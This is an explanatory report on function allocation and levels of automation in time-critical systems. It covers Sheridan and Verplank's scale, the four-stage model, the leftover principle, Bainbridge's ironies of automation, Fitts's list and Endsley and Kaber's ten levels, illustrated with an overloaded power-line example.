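# Levels of automation and the leftover principle: should people keep decision selection and action in time-critical systems?

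## What do "decision selection" and "action" mean in an automated system?

Function allocation is the part of systems design in which designers decide which tasks go to people and which go to machines. Designers of cockpits, power stations and air-defence batteries all have to do it, whether deliberately or by default. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have argued about it for more than seventy years.

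Decision selection means choosing one of the available options, and action implementation means carrying it out. Much of the argument concerns these two steps at the end of a task, which either a person or a machine can perform. Designers who automate both wherever they can, and leave the rest to people, follow what critics call the leftover principle. Choosing what to automate is hardest in time-critical tasks, where a right response given after the deadline is worth little or nothing.

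*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of automation, in which automatic devices replace "human organs of observation, decision, or effort". A machine can therefore take over observation without taking over decisions, or take over only the effort.

### An overloaded power line

Suppose that an operator in the control room of an electricity grid sees that one high-voltage line is carrying more current than its rating allows. The excess current heats the metal, and a hot line sags towards whatever stands beneath it. If the overload lasts, protective equipment will disconnect the line. Its power will then shift at once to neighbouring lines, which may overload in their turn. Say that the operator has ten minutes. (The figures in this example are invented.)

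First the operator has to notice the overload, from an alarm or a number on a screen. The operator could then ask a power station at one end of the line to produce less and a station at the other end to produce more, which takes several minutes. Opening or closing switches elsewhere would send the current by another route but might overload that route too. Cutting power to some customers would work within seconds. The operator has to select one of these options and then carry it out, by telephoning the power stations or sending commands to the switches.

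Selecting an action and carrying it out are easy to confuse because an operator who clicks on a switch seems to do both at once. The difference is easier to see when a machine does only one of them. An operator might choose a new route for the current and let a computer send the twenty switching commands in the right order. Or a computer might choose the power stations, and the operator would still have to call them.

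The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the deadline. The time required is how long the operator needs to notice, understand, choose and act. A trained person may manage all of this in ten minutes, but may still be reading the alarm after ten seconds.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale

The best-known way of describing such divisions of labour came from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people at the surface could operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed for search, recovery and repair. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied work on the seabed by itself.

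Delay was part of the problem from the start. To correct the robot's movement, a person had to wait for a picture to travel up from the seabed, interpret it, and send a command back down, and then the arm had to move. Some movements needed correcting faster than this process allowed, so a computer on the robot had to handle them by itself, while a person could keep the slower decisions. Because different steps of the same job called for different amounts of automation, the two engineers needed a vocabulary for those amounts.

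According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they also meant the scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Each point on the scale is a level of automation, a named division of a task between human and computer. The table gives the ten levels in the condensed form that most later writers use, with the power line added.

| Level | What the computer does | On the overloaded line |
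|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds and applies a remedy unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every workable remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one remedy |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens until the operator clicks "yes" |
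| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The remedy starts in sixty seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The remedy starts and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator learns of the remedy by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | A message may or may not appear |
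| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The remedy runs whatever the operator does |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what counts as consent. From level 7 up, the computer both selects and acts, and the levels differ only in what the person is told. For the power line, then, who controls the outcome depends only on the steps between level 4 and level 7.

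The condensed list also leaves out the human's functions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original, a three-page table that set the human's functions beside the computer's and joined them with arrows. The table broke each level into small acts: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what had happened.

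The wording of level 6 also changed. In the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the condensed version the person has a restricted time to veto. This is a big difference for an operator with a deadline, and designers who cite level 6 seldom have the original wording in mind.

Even level 1 has more than one reading. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, say that at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale, a person does everything until the computer carries out the decision. Johnson and colleagues say that at level 1 the person handles the entire task, including starting the action. The two accounts are probably consistent if "starting" means pressing the button that sets a machine in motion. That reading fits an underwater arm, which a motor always moves, so a person can start the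 action without performing it.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to cover "a single elemental decisive step", as their table's title put it. Level 10 means full automation of that one step, not of the whole job. The protective equipment in the power-line example measures the current, compares it with a limit and opens a switch without human approval. It works at level 10 on that narrow task, inside a control room where people make most of the other decisions. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough.

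Later researchers applied the scale to whole systems and whole teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The scale is still used. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted data-analysis software by the ten levels and found examples of only five. At the highest of these five, the software acts and then informs the user.

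A deeper complaint is that a single scale from human control to computer control forces a trade between the two. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls the scale "mind-limiting" for this reason and wants designers to aim for high human control and high automation together. The power line example gives this idea some support. An operator whose computer has already tested fifty remedies has more control over the outcome than one who must guess, at least as long as the operator can tell when the computer has missed something. Johnson and colleagues raise that worry about level 3. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to find them, much of the power over the decision has moved to the computer.

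### Four stages instead of one line

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with part of the problem by applying the scale several times over. They divided the work of a human-machine system into four stages and let each have its own level:

- information acquisition, which means gathering data, as when sensors measure the current in every line;
- information analysis, which means working out what the data imply, for instance that the line will disconnect in ten minutes if nothing changes;
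- decision and action selection, which means choosing a remedy;
- action implementation, which means putting the remedy into effect.

This report calls the third stage "decision selection". The model has no separate stage for working out the options, which the ten-point scale treats as part of deciding. Mica Endsley and David Kaber make working out the options a separate function in their own ten levels, published in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

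Rating each of the four stages separately shows precisely how two control rooms differ. In the first, sensors report every few seconds and software predicts which power lines will overload, but the operator picks the remedy without help and telephones the power stations. That room is near level 10 for the first two stages and at level 1 for the last two. The second room has the same sensors and software, and its operator also picks the remedy alone, but a single click then sets off the whole switching sequence. Selection is still manual there, while implementation is almost entirely automatic. A single number for either room would not show which stages are automated, which is what a designer most needs to know.

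Working systems can also be highly automated at some stages and barely automated at others. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, software for executive coaches that picks out unusual behaviour in the person being coached. REsCUE works at level 10 in acquiring and analysing information and at level 1 in decision selection and action. The coach has to interpret the cue and decide, for example, whether to ask another question. The designers justified the split by weighing how well people do each part, how reliably the software does it, and how serious a mistake would be. They left interpretation to the coach because coaches are good at reading people and the software is not.

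Parasuraman and colleagues intended that sort of weighing. As Mackeprang and colleagues summarise the method, a designer considers how each possible level would affect human performance at each stage, then considers criteria such as reliability, operating cost and safety, and sets an upper and a lower limit for automation. The grid operator may not have the few seconds that a coach can take over the next question without spoiling the session, so a level that looks best when people have time to think may be unusable on the grid.

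### Approval, veto and the loop

At level 5 of the scale, called approval, the machine acts only if a person approves. At level 6, called veto, it acts unless a person says no in time. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because another alarm has gone off, the remedy never starts under approval and the line disconnects, whereas under veto the remedy goes ahead, whether it is good or bad.

Neither arrangement fits neatly into the two functions. An operator who clicks "yes" approves a remedy but neither chooses it from a set of options nor carries it out. This approval comes between selection and implementation, and its value depends on whether the operator had the time and knowledge to refuse.

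Engineers and lawyers often describe these arrangements by the person's place in "the loop", a term from control engineering. In this loop, displays show the state of a process, a person reads them, decides and moves a control, and the displays then show how the process has changed. A human in the loop must act before the machine can finish, as at every level up to approval. A human on the loop watches a machine that proceeds by itself, and can step in to stop it. A human out of the loop has no effective chance to intervene before the outcome. The labels depend on what the person can actually do, so if the sixty seconds for a veto shrink to two, the operator is, for practical purposes, out of the loop, even with a veto button still available.

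Most people who work with heavy automation supervise it in some way. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define supervisory control as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, and list power plants as one setting for it. For example, an operator of the underwater arms could press one button to have an arm take a nut off a bolt. The computer turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance. If the resistance was strong, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. The operator had selected the task, and the computer ran the fast loop of turning and testing.

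Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, describe two ways a supervisor can divide control with a machine. In shared control, the person and the computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, as when a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed. In traded control, one hands the job to the other and may have to take it back later.

Much of the trouble comes from handing control back to a person, who needs situation awareness to take over. Endsley defines this as perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the grid operator, this would mean seeing that the line is over its limit, understanding that a neighbouring line is out for repair, and foreseeing that the evening rise in demand will worsen the overload. An operator who has been making adjustments all afternoon probably knows all this already, but one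 who has only watched a computer make them may have to use some of the ten minutes to work it out.

People who must take over from automation they were only watching respond more slowly and perform worse, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Hawley and colleagues trace the difficulties of supervisory control to lost situation awareness and skills that decay without practice. "Out of the loop" here describes the operator's state of mind. An operator with full authority to approve or refuse is formally in the loop, but may still have lost track of what the machine is doing. Experimenters measure the effect by return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task by hand after the automation has failed.

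A designer of the power-line system therefore faces two opposite risks. If the operator both chooses the remedy and does the switching, the ten minutes may run out. If the computer does both, the operator may be unable to step in when it picks the wrong remedy. In mixed arrangements, the person selects and the machine implements, or the reverse, with or without a step for approval or veto. The machine can gather and analyse the data in all of these arrangements. The remaining dispute is whether a person should keep decision selection, action implementation, both, or neither when the deadline is short.

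## Do designers automate all they can and leave people the rest?

Many human-factors researchers think that engineers seldom choose deliberately which steps a person should keep, and instead automate whatever the technology allows and leave the operator the rest. The researchers criticize this practice, and their criticism is strong, especially where an operator may have to take over in a hurry. But their description of it is only roughly right, because designers also leave people many tasks that a machine could do, usually to save money.

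### The leftover principle and its proviso

Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors, gave the best-known statement of the leftover principle while defending it. Hollnagel (2004) quotes the passage in *Human factors for engineers*. Chapanis saw that engineers try to automate every function they can, whatever human-factors specialists advise. He thought they had good reasons, since machines do many things faster and more reliably than people, and human labour is expensive. He concluded that it was "reasonable to mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

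Robert Bailey used the name "leftover allocation" in 1982. The usual list of three allocation strategies seems to come from William Rouse's 1991 work, which Inagaki (2003) credits in *Adaptive Automation*. Under comparison allocation, also called the compensatory principle, designers give each task to whichever does it better, person or machine. Under leftover allocation, people get the tasks that no available technology can do. Under economic allocation, people also keep any task that would cost more to automate than to pay someone to do.

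In their 2000 paper on the four stages, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described a practice that mixes the last two. As quoted in the blog essay *A Mature Role for Automation*, they wrote that designers automate each subsystem wherever that brings it an economic benefit, and leave the operator to manage the rest. They objected that "the sum of subsystem optimizations does not typically lead to whole system optimization". Suppose a grid company automates voltage control, which saves one salary, and later automates routine switching, which saves another. Each project pays for itself, but neither budget accounts for the risk that the software will fail and the one remaining operator, who has done neither job for months, will have to do both by hand.

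In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods accept Chapanis's reasoning on one condition. Designers should automate a task fully only if they can guarantee that the machine will always work correctly and never suddenly need a person's help. To guarantee this, they would have to anticipate every situation the machine could meet. Hollnagel and Woods think this is rarely possible and wonder whether it ever is. Without the condition, they say, the principle rests on an untested hope that people can do whatever the machine cannot.

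### What is left over

Hollnagel and Woods divide the tasks left to people by the reason nobody automated them. Some are chores for which a machine would cost more than it saved, such as loading a conveyor belt, sweeping a floor or assembling a small batch of products. Others are too complex, too rare or too irregular to automate, and may include handling situations that the designers could not analyse or never imagined.

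The chores may make a job dull, but people can do them, and most can wait. The hard cases are more troubling in a time-critical system. An odd combination of faults on the grid goes to the operator because the software can't handle it, and the line will still disconnect in ten minutes. Hollnagel points out that it is unreasonable to expect an operator, often alone, to solve during an emergency a problem that a team of designers could not solve calmly at their desks with every resource they needed.

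### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation affects operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. Designers make errors too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though the people who held the data were reluctant to publish it. The designer also cannot remove the operator entirely, because somebody must do "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that may not suit a person, perhaps with little support.

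The tasks left to people nearly always include watching the automation and taking over or calling for help when it goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the automation, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

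Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, then correct too far, so the output swings around the target. Experts who have spent a year watching a computer run the process may control it like beginners again. They also have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet people usually have to take over because something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

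Operators also need two kinds of knowledge. The first is a general understanding of the plant, which people build up by trying things and seeing what happens, and largely forget if they only hear it in a classroom. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The second is knowledge of what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The grid operator has only ten minutes to save the line. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to act at once can act only on minimal information.

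The last difficulty is supervising a computer that selects decisions. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at most judge whether its choices look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement would be a reliable check. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Designers could make the computer decide more slowly, by methods a person can follow, but they would lose some of its benefit. Bainbridge also reports a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators went on making every decision themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

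This last argument weakens the case for making the machine wait for a person's approval. If a grid operator has neither the time nor the means to assess a proposed remedy, their approval delays the remedy without checking it. People who review the work of AI agents can end up in the same position. The argument is weaker where a person can judge a result without retracing how the computer reached it. For example, an operator may not be able to repeat a calculation comparing fifty remedies, but can see that the chosen one would cut power to a hospital.

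Bainbridge's paper is short, and much of its argument is based on what psychologists knew about attention, memory and skill. Experimenters have since tested more directly the problem of taking over from automation. The paper does not show how often this problem led to accidents in plants. Some of the ironies also weaken when the automation is mediocre, because frequent alarms give operators practice, so the problem is worst in systems that almost never need an operator to step in.

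### Fitts's list and the compensatory principle

Designers who follow the compensatory principle start from what people and machines are each good at. Its classic statement is a list in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, with Chapanis among the other authors. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all eleven entries. Five name strengths of machines:

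- responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely;
- performing repetitive, routine tasks;
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely;
- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation;
- doing many different things at once.

The other six were strengths of people, and most have not lasted. De Winter and Dodou noted that computers could already beat people, in some circumstances, at chess, recognising faces, lip-reading and answering general-knowledge questions. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked people to compare humans with the machines of the day, and the respondents favoured machines on three of the six. Those answers are opinions, not test results, but AI has since become much more capable in these areas.

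| Human strength in 1951 | Position now |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Overtaken; people already rated machines higher in 2015 |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Overtaken for many kinds of pattern, such as faces |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Overtaken in much software work, where AI agents change their plan when a step fails; less clear in physical work |
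| Storing large amounts of information and recalling what is relevant | Overtaken |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Overtaken on many tasks, since machine learning works in this way |
| Exercising judgement | Disputed; statistical prediction rivals human judgement on some questions, but "judgement" has no agreed test |

Hollnagel could still write in 2004 that machines were far from matching people in perception, reasoning and memory. A designer who applied the list literally today would give people very few tasks. The compensatory principle would then give the same result as the leftover principle, because the tasks people do better would be the few that machines cannot yet do well.

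Nehemiah Jordan anticipated this in 1963 when he argued that the more exactly people can be compared with machines, the less anyone needs the people. James Reason later put it as a paradox: if designers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if they cannot, they must rely on the vague flexibility of a human being. De Winter and Dodou answer that Fitts and his coauthors had credited people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, and cite the 1951 report's remark that nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively. Machines can now do this through machine learning, which makes the reply much weaker.

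Another objection to the list, and Hollnagel's main one, is that functions depend on one another, so reassigning one changes the rest. An operator choosing a remedy for the power line draws on what they learned while watching it all afternoon. If a designer moves the watching to a computer because computers watch better, the choice left to the operator gets harder. Inagaki adds that people's abilities vary. Someone who is better than the machine at a task in the morning may be worse after ten hours, or with thirty seconds left. Sheridan made the practical objection that using the list requires data on how well people and machines do each task in its particular setting, which designers mostly do not have.

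The list's eleven entries also give no rule for whether a machine's strength or a person's should take priority when a task needs both and the deadline is short. An overloaded line, for example, needs a quick response, which Fitts and his coauthors counted as a machine's strength, and judgement, which they counted as a person's.

Hollnagel prefers a complementarity principle, under which the functions of people and machines deliberately overlap so that a task can move from one to the other as conditions change. De Winter and Dodou reply that such theories are useful background but, unlike Fitts's list, do not show an engineer whether to automate a given function. They defend the list as a scientific theory of how designers allocate functions, not as a design method, and judge it by standards such as simplicity and fit with the facts. Its main claim is that designers automate a function if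 the machine does it better and otherwise do not automate it. They say more elaborate models account for more of the circumstances but apply to fewer systems.

They also show that Fitts and his coauthors already knew about most of the problems critics later raised. The 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It warned that pilots might lose their skill by relying on the autopilot, and that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they have been following the traffic. Fitts himself was less attached to the list than its defenders are. In 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

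### What designers actually do

De Winter and Dodou think that practice supports the list. In aircraft, robots and cars, machines mostly gather data and handle routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. But the leftover principle predicts the same pattern. For most of the twentieth century, the tasks that engineers could automate were largely the ones that machines did better, so we can't tell from a finished system which principle its designers followed. The two principles lead to different designs only where a machine can do a task but does it worse than a person, because an engineer following the leftover principle would still automate it.

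In 1997, Older and colleagues reviewed function allocation methods, drawing on the opinions of practitioners who use them, and found that Fitts's list and its variants were still the most widely used. This is weak evidence against the claim that designers automate all they can and leave people the rest, because an engineer who works that way needs no allocation method and is unlikely to appear in a review of people who use one.

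Researchers who criticize the leftover principle rely mostly on cases and experience. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined "automation abuse" as automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and said that it tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Hollnagel finds the same tendency in the history of industrial control. Machines first took over the small, constant corrections that keep a process on target, then whole operations such as starting a pump, and later much of the monitoring. People still set the goals and did whatever monitoring remained. We would expect the leftover principle to produce this pattern over a century, but the same pattern would appear if machines simply became better at one task after another.

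Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give the recent example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. Boeing had added software to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s and insisted that pilots who knew those models needed no further training. Pilots did not learn that the software existed until after the first crash. When it pushed the nose down in that crash, the crew had to deal with it without knowing what it was. This is a clear case of designers leaving people a task without asking whether they could do it, but one case cannot show how common the practice is.

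One counterexample is the airliner collision-avoidance system that Inagaki describes. It detects another aircraft on a collision course and issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots are supposed to begin following within five seconds. Its designers automated the decision but left the action to the pilots, although autopilots had been flying climbs and descents for decades.

*Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, recommends that designers of new systems in the nuclear industry first ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, they have to divide the tasks between people and machines. Under this advice, they would still discuss how to divide a function that they could automate completely but do not have to. Engineers may not follow the advice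 in practice.

This evidence suggests that designers automate what pays rather than all they can, and often give too little thought to the person who gets the rest. The chores that Hollnagel and Woods list as left to people support this, since a machine can sweep a floor. Nobody seems to have measured well how often designers neglect the operator.

### The case for automating first

Designers who start from the technology have a better case than critics sometimes allow. Chapanis's three reasons, speed, cost and reliability, are real advantages, and speed matters most when time is short. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, report that car makers automate more of the driving mainly to reduce the human errors that lead to crashes, and that designers also hope to free people from a monotonous task.

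The designer can also point to fully automated functions that work. Automatic fire extinguishers and the protective equipment on power lines operate without a human decision. Antilock brakes release and reapply the pressure on a wheel many times faster than any driver could. These would be bad designs if the leftover principle were always harmful, but hardly anyone thinks they are.

Sometimes automating too little causes harm. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was heading for a mountain near Cali, Colombia, when an alarm sounded. The pilots at once applied full thrust to climb, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft, were still extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot ever wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. The designers had left this small, well-defined action to the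 pilots, who had only seconds to do it.

Critics reply that these successes are narrow and meet or nearly meet Hollnagel and Woods's condition. No machine always works, so the condition is too strict if taken literally. The successful systems seldom require a person to take over partway through an emergency. When antilock brakes fail, the driver normally still has ordinary brakes. But if a car steers itself until the lane markings disappear, the driver must then take over at speed. In a simulator study by Merat, Louw and colleagues, drivers left their lane more often after such a failure if they had also been busy with another task.

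Merat and Louw explain that the technology-first approach may have seemed safer than it was because engineers developed it largely on factory floors, where a worker could start and stop a task and a slow handover did no harm. On a road, there may be no time for a slow handover. Even a function that works perfectly can change how people behave. Hollnagel argues that today's roads would be very safe if everybody still drove at the speeds of the 1940s, but drivers have offset much of the safety improvement by going faster.

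*To automate or not to automate* (2023) turns the condition into a design rule, the "cliff-edge" principle. Designers should wait to automate a task until the technology can take it over completely, and meanwhile use the technology to help people with particular problems. This would rule out the self-steering car that needs its driver to step in, but allow the antilock brakes. It would also delay any partial automation that prevents more accidents than it causes, so more people would have accidents in the meantime.

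For time-critical systems, the condition can therefore favour more automation as well as less. If engineers can fully specify a fast function and nobody has to step in when the machine fails, the condition gives no reason to keep a person in it. Bainbridge accepted automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If a person will sometimes have to take over, the designer has to weigh the cost of keeping someone ready to do so against the salaries saved. Bainbridge suggested regular turns at manual control and practice on simulators, and thought that the most successful systems, where people hardly ever step in, might need the most spending on training.

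## What are Endsley and Kaber's ten levels of automation?

Training can keep operators ready to take over, but they still have little to do between emergencies. Mica Endsley and David Kaber wanted people to always keep a share of the work, so that they would already know the system's state when something failed. Their ten levels of automation describe ways to divide that work, from manual control to full automation.

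### Why they built the taxonomy

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley described the practice they hoped to replace. They called it a technological approach, but it is the same as the leftover principle. They thought designers used it to save on staff costs. They objected that it gives the operator a fragmented set of tasks, which is hard to teach, and that the designer has considered only normal operation.

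Endsley and Kaber named three roles that people tend to end up in, and thought people were poorly suited to all three. A supervisor watches a computer run the process and takes over when it goes wrong. A monitor scans displays for a critical event, such as a needle passing a limit. A passive information processor follows what a computer or a colleague is doing and accepts or rejects it. A grid operator who only clicks "yes" or "no" to a computer's remedies is a passive information processor, even if the computer can't act until the operator clicks.

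Two of their examples come from aviation. A Boeing 747 over the Pacific was losing power in one engine, and the autopilot's corrections hid the effect from the crew. When the corrections stopped, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control. At Detroit in 1987, an MD-80 airliner took off with its flaps wrongly set and crashed, killing all but one person on board. The crew had relied on an automatic warning, which failed, instead of checking the flaps themselves.

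Kaber and Endsley instead proposed considering the abilities of both the person and the computer, during failures as well as normal operation. The designer lists the system's functions and then the tasks within each. Monitoring, for instance, includes scanning displays, reading instruments and converting the readings into a useful form. The designer then matches these tasks to the person or computer that can do them.

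This is close to the compensatory principle but adds the aim of keeping the operator involved. That aim could justify leaving a task with a person even when the computer does it better, which neither the leftover principle nor the compensatory principle would allow.

### Four functions and ten levels

Endsley and Kaber drew the taxonomy from four kinds of work: advanced manufacturing, air traffic control, flying aircraft and teleoperation. In all four, the operator pursues several goals at once, and tasks of varying importance to those goals compete for attention. The work is demanding and time is short. Running a power grid was not on their list but fits this description. They expected the levels to suit nuclear power stations, oil refineries and foundries too.

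They also found that these jobs share four functions: monitoring, generating, selecting and implementing. Monitoring is scanning displays to perceive the system's state, and generating is working out options or strategies for reaching the goals. Selecting and implementing are their names for decision selection and action implementation.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* points out that researchers had mostly assigned each task either to a person or to a machine. Endsley and Kaber also allowed the two to share a function. The table shows who holds each function at each level. The last column is an addition that follows from their descriptions of the levels.

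| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Must the response wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human | Yes |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both | Yes |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer | Yes |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both | Yes |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer | Yes |
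| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | Yes, for consent |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer | Yes |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | No |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | No |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | No |

The names are not all self-explanatory, and some are easier to grasp on the overloaded power line, where the operator has ten minutes:

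1. Manual control: the operator spots the overload on a meter, thinks of the possible remedies, picks one and works every switch by hand.
2. Action support: the computer also watches the line and sounds an alarm. The operator thinks of a remedy and picks it, then operates the switches with some help, perhaps from software that holds the voltage steady meanwhile.
3. Batch processing: the operator works out a sequence of twenty switching commands and hands it to the computer, which runs it.
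4. Shared control: the computer suggests remedies alongside the operator's own, and the operator picks one. The computer then sends the switching commands while the operator telephones the power stations.
5. Decision support: the two again draw up the list together and the operator picks, but the computer now carries out the whole remedy.
6. Blended decision making: the computer picks a remedy from the joint list. The operator consents or picks a different one, and the computer carries it out.
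7. Rigid system: the computer offers three remedies and accepts no others. The operator has to pick one of them, and the computer does the rest.
8. Automated decision making: the operator can add a remedy to the list, such as one that spares a hospital, but the computer picks and acts.
9. Supervisory control: the computer finds, picks and carries out a remedy by itself. The operator watches and can step in.
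10. Full automation: the computer does the watching as well, and the operator cannot intervene.

Some levels closely resemble existing equipment. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, matched five of them to the controls of the MD-11, a large airliner, to build a simulator. Batch processing is something like setting a heading or an altitude and letting the autopilot hold it. Decision support resembles entering a whole flight plan into the flight computer. In shared control, the pilot switches between the flight computer and a panel for setting speed or heading directly, and keeps checking which mode is active. Under supervisory control, the aircraft flies itself, but the pilot can interrupt and enter a new plan.

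The simulator showed the same displays for batch processing, decision support, supervisory control and full automation. Nobody could tell from the screens whether the pilot was choosing the route or only watching the aircraft follow one. The level depends on how tasks are divided between the person and the computer, so two crews with identical equipment may be working at different levels.

### How the ten levels fit together

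With four functions and three possible holders for each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible combinations, of which Endsley and Kaber chose ten. In eight of the ten, the person and the computer share at least one function. The other two are manual control and full automation.

From one level to the next, the computer's total share of the work rises or stays the same, but its share of a single function can fall. Suppose that a level scores one point for each function the person and computer share and two for each function the computer performs alone. The ten levels then score 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Levels 3 and 4 tie, as do levels 6 and 7. The computer handles implementation alone at level 3, shares it at level 4 and handles it alone again at level 5. It shares selection at level 6, has no part in it at level 7 and handles it alone at level 8. It generates options alone at level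 7 but shares that function with the person at level 8.

The order is therefore reasonable if all four functions matter equally, but they seldom do in an emergency. At level 7, the person regains sole charge of selecting, which may surprise a designer who reads "level 7" as "more automated than level 6".

An operator with sole charge of selecting does not necessarily have more control. At level 6 the operator can reject the computer's choice and propose their own remedy. At level 7 the operator chooses alone, but only from the computer's list, and if all three remedies on it would black out the hospital, the choice is worth very little. The operator's control therefore depends on the entry under "generating" as well as the one under "selecting". A designer who promises that "a human makes the decision" could mean a free choice, as at level 3, or a choice from the computer's list, as at level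 7.

The table leaves out some common arrangements. The computer's part in selecting is never larger than its part in implementing, which excludes 27 of the 81 combinations. Inagaki describes one of the excluded arrangements, an airliner collision-avoidance system in which the computer chooses between climbing and descending and the pilots fly the manoeuvre.

The taxonomy also has no level at which the computer does all the monitoring and calls a person only when there is something to decide. The person has at least a part in monitoring at every level up to 9. This fits the aim of keeping people involved, but it is hard to reconcile with Kaber and Endsley's view, which Bainbridge shared, that people make poor monitors. At level 9, the operator's only tasks are to monitor and to step in, so in practice the level gives them the role that the taxonomy was supposed to spare them.

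In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley later used a simpler sequence of five steps without the reversals: fully manual, implementation aiding, decision aiding, supervisory control and full autonomy. Endsley also sets the level separately for each job the system does, such as recognising objects or guiding a vehicle, and allows it to change as needs change. A grid company could then fully automate voltage control while an operator still chose the remedies for overloaded lines.

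### What it takes to keep both selection and action

Under Endsley and Kaber's ten levels, a person selects alone at levels 1 to 5 and at level 7, but has a part in implementation only at levels 1, 2 and 4. Designers who want people to keep both decision selection and action can therefore choose only from those three levels. The person does all the selecting and implementing only at level 1. At levels 2 and 4, "both" the person and the computer implement, which covers a wide range. The operator might guide a switch throughout its movement or make one telephone call while the computer does everything else.

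At levels 3, 5 and 7, the person chooses the remedy and the computer carries it out. This saves the time it would take to carry out the remedy by hand, which on the power line might be several minutes of telephoning, but not the time needed to notice the overload, understand it and choose. An operator who needs four minutes to decide at level 5 will delay the remedy by four minutes, however fast the switches are.

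At levels 1 to 7, the response has to wait for a person. The operator must first make a selection at levels 1 to 5 and at level 7. At level 6 the computer makes the selection, but in Endsley and Kaber's description it goes ahead only if the person consents. From level 8 up, the computer can respond by itself. Level 8 could still cause a delay if the designer made the computer wait for the operator to add options to the list, though nothing in the table requires that.

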